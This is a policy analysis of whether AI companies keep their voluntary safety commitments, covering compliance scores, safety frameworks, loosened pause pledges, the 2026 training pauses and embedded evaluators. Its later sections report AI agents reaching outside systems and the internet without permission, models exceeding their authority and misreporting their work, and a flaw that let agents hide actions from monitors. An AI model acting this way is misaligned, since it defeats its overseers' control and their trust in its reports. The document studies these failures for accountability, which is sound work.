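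There was also a political reason. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A stricter text might have had fewer signatures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the Accord as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise describes it as in many ways a positive step that leaves questions unanswered.

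Competition law may also have discouraged the companies from agreeing on precise terms. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

Critics object that the companies define the standard, run the tests and judge the results. Desai points out that two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks.

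The case for flexibility is strong for test methods and technical thresholds, where knowledge changes from one model to the next, but much weaker for the conditions that are still missing. Rules that bar auditors from examining controls they designed, or that require a published summary of each audit, would not go out of date when a company released a new model. Financial auditing has long had rules on independence, and California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. The complexity that Trump described is, if anything, a reason to settle in advance how much access an auditor gets, because an outsider who sees only what the company chooses to show will find it hard to judge whether the controls are good.

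## Have AI companies done what they promised?

Outsiders usually have to judge AI companies' promises by what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues accepted this limit when they scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments of 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They counted only material the companies had released by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. Each company could therefore control its own score by deciding what to disclose.

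### Scoring a single promise

The companies promised that their reports on new models would include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A company received the point if it had published results of such testing, also called red-teaming, and only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI passed. OpenAI passed because its report on the o1 model set out what outside testers had found. Amazon failed because it had described how staff, outsiders and automated tools attacked its Nova models but had not published the results.

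A company scores zero whether it never ran a test or ran it and kept the results private. That is fair here because the companies had promised to publish, but it is less fair for most of the other indicators, since only the sixth commitment required companies to tell the public anything.

### Results for the 16 companies

OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, and had about five months to publish something. The average score was 53%, or 52% in the abstract by Wang and colleagues that the conference published.

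The results varied far more between promises than the average suggests.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Include AI systems in an existing reward scheme for finding flaws | 7 |
| Have staff red-team models for misuse, harms to society and security risks | 7 |
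| Publish the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Share non-public information about risks with government | 2 |
| Red-team models for every risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies earned the point for the forum commitment just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. In the detailed tables, the average is 23% and 10 companies are at zero, because Palantir gets full marks by default for not building frontier models. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, so some of the zeros may reflect caution. However, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three measures in the commitments, which suggests the others could have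 disclosed more.

Default marks also raised the scores for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Excluding the labelling commitment lowers the average score from 53% to about 47% across the remaining 26 indicators.

### From disclosure to conduct

A company can also earn a point for work it did badly. For example, the indicator for internal red-teaming is based on which risks the tests covered, not how long they lasted. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of the GPT-4o model into one week. A former or current employee said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

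Assessors can disagree even about a published scheme. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted by Transformer, complained in 2024 that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who found flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because it had extended the scheme to cover such problems. OpenAI may have changed the scheme in the meantime, or Wang and colleagues may have read it differently. Stein-Perlman thought the White House wording was so vague that a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied.

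Stein-Perlman also noted that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test for this but said it did test whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. The commitments promise to give the risk of self-copying "significant attention", and whether Meta's testing meets that standard is a matter of opinion.

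The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The first group had little extra time to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its practices already fitted the commitments better. The same self-selection problem complicated the research on Responsible Care. The study also has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison.

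In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions about compliance by asking the seven original signatories what they had done. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws and reporting to the public. Her findings are less likely to reflect gaps in the companies' published documents, because the companies could answer her directly, but she still had to rely on their own accounts.

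### Who met the Seoul deadline?

One of the Seoul commitments is much easier to check, which is the promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the companies that have published one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had done so by March 2025, including ten of the sixteen that had signed in Seoul.

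| When the framework appeared | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Between the Seoul and Paris summits | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Draft at the time of the Paris summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Not on METR's list in March 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

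Most of the frameworks in the second row came out in the week or so before the Paris summit. This timing is good evidence that the deadline had an effect. Companies may also have been preparing for European rules, but those rules did not require anything that week.

xAI's draft covered only future models. The company promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

The text gave the six companies in the last row no obvious excuse, since it made no exception for signatories that were behind the leaders. Some may have decided that the promise no longer applied to them. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral and Z.ai are harder to excuse because both continued to release advanced models. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai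 still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

### What independent ratings find

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. The experts graded each company in six areas, including its safety framework, and the institute averaged their grades.

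| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of its grade. Mistral signed and came last, below two companies that had not signed, and Z.ai, a signatory, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which had not signed. The four highest grades went to signatories, but three of them had published frameworks before the summit.

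The experts found that the leading companies had made their frameworks more complete. But the documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. The experts also criticised four companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding.

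These grades measure companies against the experts' own standards of good practice rather than the companies' promises, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a D. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised, so a company may lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

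OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F after the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. Some of the decline may come from the indicators on safety incidents and military use that the institute added between editions. The low marks for frameworks are more persuasive than the exact ranking, because readers can check whether a published document contains a numerical threshold or names someone who can halt a release.

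### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report at the time. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day a senior Google manager said the report was missing because the release was "experimental". Yet Google had already made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

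A short report appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests. The tests had shown significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The update mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, name the outsiders who tested each model and count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It added that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

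It is hard to prove that the late report breached a commitment, because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text sets a date for such reports. Google could therefore claim to have complied, although a report published three weeks after the model cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In Seoul the companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess risks. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google explicitly broke this promise because it would not say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Google later told TIME that it had given the model to the UK institute and to outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. That disclosure fulfilled the promise, but it came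 five months after the release and under pressure from members of Parliament.

Google also admitted that the UK institute received the model only after its release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves that choice to Google. Four developers had promised the British government in November 2023 that they would open their models to testing before release, but three had not yet given the institute this access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

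Other companies have also delayed safety reports, as Google did. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That argument relies on the commitments' limited scope and may be correct under their text, but it lets the company decide which of its products the public should learn about.

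### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and the same chips can train or run products, so keeping the promise would leave fewer chips for products.

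The team lasted less than a year. Goldman (2024) reports that its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised resources. According to the summary in Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and the team's share never came close to 20%. Leike also complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power.

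Later that year, OpenAI told US senators who had asked about the pledge that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured in July 2023 "to AI safety over a multi-year period". This wording is broader than the original promise, because AI safety can include tests and filters for current products, and it gives no end date.

The original promise was also imprecise. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. OpenAI could also keep the promise in full while safety research received a shrinking share of its resources. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. At 5% a year, the team would get 5 units annually. If the company's total grew to 1,000 units by the fourth year, the team's share that year would be 0.5%.

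daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at 1–2%. That is far below 20%, and it could match the lowest reading of the pledge only if OpenAI's total capacity had grown at least two and a half times since July 2023.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time to use the rest. But it dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power, and the sources agree that the team did not get what it expected. The evidence for a broken promise is fairly strong, though it comes largely from people who were unhappy with how OpenAI treated the team. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much computing power the work received each year, but it had not promised to do so. Although the pledge included a number and a time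 limit, outsiders could not check it without a yearly schedule and a public record.

### The Munich accord on elections

Technology companies made a much shorter-term commitment at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They wanted to limit AI-generated content that deceives voters, such as the fake recording of President Biden's voice that told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the January primary. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) notes that more than 40 countries, with over four billion people, were due to vote that year.

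Most of the eight commitments describe an effort rather than a result. Companies promised to seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms and address it appropriately. They also promised to tell the public how they were doing so, keep in touch with academics and campaign groups, and support public awareness. A platform could claim to have met the detection commitment even if it found very little of the deceptive content it carried.

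Nobody was responsible for checking what each signatory of the accord had done. The conference did organise follow-up meetings, including a roundtable in February 2025 with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and campaign groups.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the accord a year after its launch and counted 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. It concluded that voluntary commitments could not replace enforceable rules and outside oversight. The Center, a law and policy institute, had long favoured such rules, but its point about oversight is hard to dispute because only the platforms had the data to judge how much deceptive content they had missed.

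Figures from Meta and OpenAI are consistent with the companies having kept the accord. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. OpenAI said it had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US candidates and other leading politicians in the month before the presidential election. But these figures don't measure how much deceptive content went undetected. OpenAI's refusals also may not have resulted from the accord, because the company had announced limits on images of candidates in January 2024, before anyone signed.

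If AI did less damage to the 2024 elections than many people had feared, the accord may deserve some credit. It is also possible that people who wanted to mislead voters found older methods cheaper and just as effective, so there was little damage from AI to prevent.

### Which promises do companies keep?

AI companies have mostly kept promises that require little of them, that outsiders can easily check or that describe what they already did. A company that wants to sell a model will explain what the model can do, and joining a forum takes little effort. Companies have done worse on promises that require them to use scarce computing power, give outsiders access to a model before its release or publish results that might be embarrassing.

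There are exceptions, as some companies failed to keep easy commitments and companies scored well on a harder one. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws is fairly cheap and has to be public to work, yet half of the White House signatories had no scheme that met the commitment. Six Seoul signatories missed a deadline for publishing a document. Labelling AI-generated images and sound takes substantial engineering work, but the eight companies that make them scored an average of 84% for it. Many of those companies had joined an industry body that was developing a common standard, which may have lowered the cost for each of them.

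The link between visibility and compliance also partly reflects how researchers measure compliance. When they count silence as failure, promises that companies keep in private will appear broken. Companies scored low on protecting model weights, but an inspector with access to their security records might score them quite differently. OpenAI's computing pledge is better evidence that companies neglect what outsiders cannot see, because people inside the company supplied the information, but it is a single case.

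Cost plausibly affects which promises companies keep, and the ten-firm example fits that explanation. However, nobody has measured what each AI promise costs, so people may judge a promise cheap because companies kept it. Ranking the promises by cost before checking who had kept them would give stronger evidence.

The evidence that companies keep promises they were already carrying out is stronger for frameworks, since three leading companies had published theirs before the Seoul summit. This is also the least encouraging part of the pattern, because promising to do what a company already does changes nothing, even if the company fully complies. The frameworks published just before the Paris summit are the best evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed what companies did. They show that a public deadline can get a company to write down its policy, but not that the company then tested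 its models more carefully or made them safer.

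## Do AI commitments hold when keeping them is costly?

Publishing a safety framework takes little besides staff time, but following it can require much larger sacrifices. A developer that pauses training loses weeks while its rivals keep working, and one that withholds a finished model also loses sales. Nobody can know whether such a promise will hold until keeping it means losing time, money or position to a competitor. A company that expects those losses can also rewrite the promise beforehand, as several AI companies have done.

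### Pledges that companies loosened

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter sets of safeguards as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place in time. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, included a duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The duty did not depend on what other companies did.

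Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has one list of measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and a more ambitious list of measures the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models, such as one that could help a team of experts make biological weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. Under the industry list, the developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal such a model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing safeguards to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the threat. A company that lacked the required safeguards had to stop under the old policy, but under the new one it describes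 the gap in a public Risk Report.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. The think tank RAND had described the highest level of protection against theft by states as "currently not possible".

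Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. The company says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Announcing a weaker pledge was more honest, but the new policy drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals in the case where it matters most, when rivals carry on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

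Strictly speaking, Anthropic amended its promise, which the old policy allowed. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, according to its own list.

The new policy promises less than the old one but contains more procedure, so outsiders may learn more about the company. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although it calls these goals "not hard commitments".

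OpenAI had loosened its own rules ten months earlier, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the framework allows the company to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement.

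Google gave up a different kind of promise, a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue. It published the list in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed it in February 2025. Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Keeping the pledge had meant giving up some military work that Google's competitors could take.

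All three companies cited competition, and all three openly changed the text of their commitments. That is better than what happened to many corporate climate targets for 2020, which disappeared without a report. Because the companies changed the text, a count of broken promises would miss all three cases.

### What companies gave up in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly accessed outside computer systems without permission. Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI did the most, in four steps.

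| What OpenAI held back | When | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident, announced on 18 August | To secure research systems and extend monitoring | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold when OpenAI announced it on 18 August | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended | Restarted on 28 August |
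| Training of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had gained limited internet access | Resumed after OpenAI fixed flaws and cut off internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Announced on 28 September | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

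Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. It now produces much of a model's skill at long tasks, so a company that stops it gives up a lot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did.

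The pauses were short, however, which gave rivals little time to pull ahead, and none covered the whole company. In August, OpenAI delayed its largest training run but continued smaller ones. The September pause was broader but lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

An incident in September also gave an early indication of how well OpenAI followed its new procedures. Fortune (2026) reported in August that staff had to pause a training run immediately if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after a model got onto the internet on 20 September, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied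 to that alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the largest sacrifice, because the model was nearly ready to sell. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The delay does not seem to have put OpenAI behind its competitors. The model's successor came out two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the successor beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

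OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, and it is less clear that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. It may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, since the report compares it with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not published a passing score, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the original standard or OpenAI lowered it.

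Anthropic at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In a 31 August post on its alignment and security work, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It had stopped these particular activities while maintaining that a general pause was unnecessary.

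Meta's restraint is harder to assess. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He used the delay to suggest that companies could make such decisions on their own, so the industry did not need a collective slowdown.

### Did the frameworks cause the restraint?

A company may hold back a model to keep a written promise or for other reasons. One way to tell is to compare what each company did with what its framework required at the time.

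Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had required safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. This is the clearest case for the framework, because OpenAI accepted delays before it was sure that the model had crossed a threshold set 16 months earlier.

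The framework explains the other decisions less well. The two-week pause applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, OpenAI stopped training because its containment had failed. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, and an agent can get out of containment through a configuration error without crossing one.

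GPT-6.1 Astra is an intermediate case. OpenAI interprets its framework as requiring protection against unauthorised actions by a Critical model, and Jain's objections concerned that kind of behaviour. But the framework sets no published score below which a model is too disobedient to release, so OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 with extra monitoring and claimed to comply.

By August, Anthropic's policy no longer contained the old pledge to pause, so that pledge cannot explain its halts. OpenAI held back more than Anthropic, although its framework expressly allows it to loosen its safeguards when a rival does. A comparison of two companies proves little, but the wording of their frameworks would not have helped much in predicting which of them would pause.

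The incidents fit the timing of the pauses better. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the July incident and stopped training again on the day of the September one. The company told reporters that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the July incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But its announcement attributed the slowdown to both that incident and Astra's possible Critical rating.

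Fear of legal action may have added to the pressure. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might have a claim for damage. The state lawsuits over ChatGPT came in October, too late to have caused the pauses, but the Federal Trade Commission had reportedly been investigating AI companies for months. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would have been hard to explain to investors.

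There is less evidence of pressure from government and staff. No US agency ordered a pause, and President Trump praised the companies for policing themselves. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 the day before it signed the White House Accord, though the timing may be a coincidence. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development after researchers left the company and warned about the dangers of AI. This links staff pressure to his public statements, but not to any particular pause.

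OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1. Customers give agents access to their files and accounts, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did is a bad product. Jain said OpenAI had to balance a model's persistence on hard tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Because withholding the model protected both customers and sales, the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that fell only on people who aren't its customers.

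Together, the incidents are the most likely cause of the two training pauses, and the framework probably influenced the security restrictions on Astra. OpenAI has since started to turn its response into rules. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced such documents and thought frontier training should take place without live internet access. A ban on internet access is easy to state and test, so a future breach could at least be judged against a written rule.

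Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The executives who withheld it could have released it, and no rule would have required them to tell anyone about the test results first.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' commitments depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's new policy commits in an appendix to follow its stricter, industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause on rivals permits weaker safeguards after another developer has weakened its own.

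An example shows when the first kind of promise can work. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause. Each pause reduces a shared danger, which is worth 4 to each company. Pausing alone sets a company back 10 because its rival gets ahead, while pausing together sets each back only 2. The table gives the result for one company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 6 | −6 |
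| Company carries on | 4 | 0 |

Neither company would pause alone, but each prefers to pause if the other does, because a payoff of 6 is better than 4. A conditional promise is enough without a penalty, because neither company has a reason to cheat once both believe it.

Now suppose that carrying on during a rival's pause also brings in new customers worth 5. A company that cheats gets 9, more than the 6 from a joint pause, so each is tempted to free ride. The promise then holds only if the other company would notice quickly and resume its own work, reducing the cheat's result to 0.

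Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company has paused training. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have kept its training paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. Anthropic's condition that it must be "confident" about other developers' conduct is reasonable, but it may never be met as long as nobody can verify that conduct.

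A clause like OpenAI's has a different weakness. If every developer had one, a single careless release could allow all the others to lower their standards, and each reduction might justify the next. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow that decline, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept the promise. OpenAI did not cite the clause in the posts announcing its August and September measures, even though Anthropic was saying at the time that it had no need to pause.

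### Evaluators inside the companies

People who work inside a company could see things its rivals and the public cannot. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would also admit evaluators with this access.

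Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Like the factory-paid auditors in Gujarat, Accenture depends on the company it examines, and it could lose the joint business as well as its fee.

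In October, Anthropic gave similar access to six researchers from METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may examine the company's safety practices as well as its models. Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports, but it can ask them to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers that it removed something and whether it thought the removal was justified.

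OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with assessors. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

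These agreements are narrower than METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six researchers | Six people for four months from Apollo, and a six-week project by Transluce |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | A separate topic for each, such as METR's study of one large training run |
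| Access | Close to that of an employee | Agreed project by project, without the company's internal messaging system |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block reports but can ask for specific removals | Varies, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Some of OpenAI's terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. An employee's account of a skipped safety check might therefore reach the public only as a note that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

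OpenAI describes the agreements as part of its work under the White House Accord, which requires only an external auditor or evaluator. The agreements may well meet that requirement. Altman's pledge went further, and the three former employees regard the agreements as a retreat from it. OpenAI plans a longer study with Transluce for early 2027 and is discussing a broader one with METR, so the November projects could still be a first stage.

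Even limited access has been useful. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times.

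Small teams and immature tests limit what evaluators can achieve. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of inspectors and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell's company sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute, given how many documents and test results a large developer produces. As for the tests, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings in which researchers tested a model.

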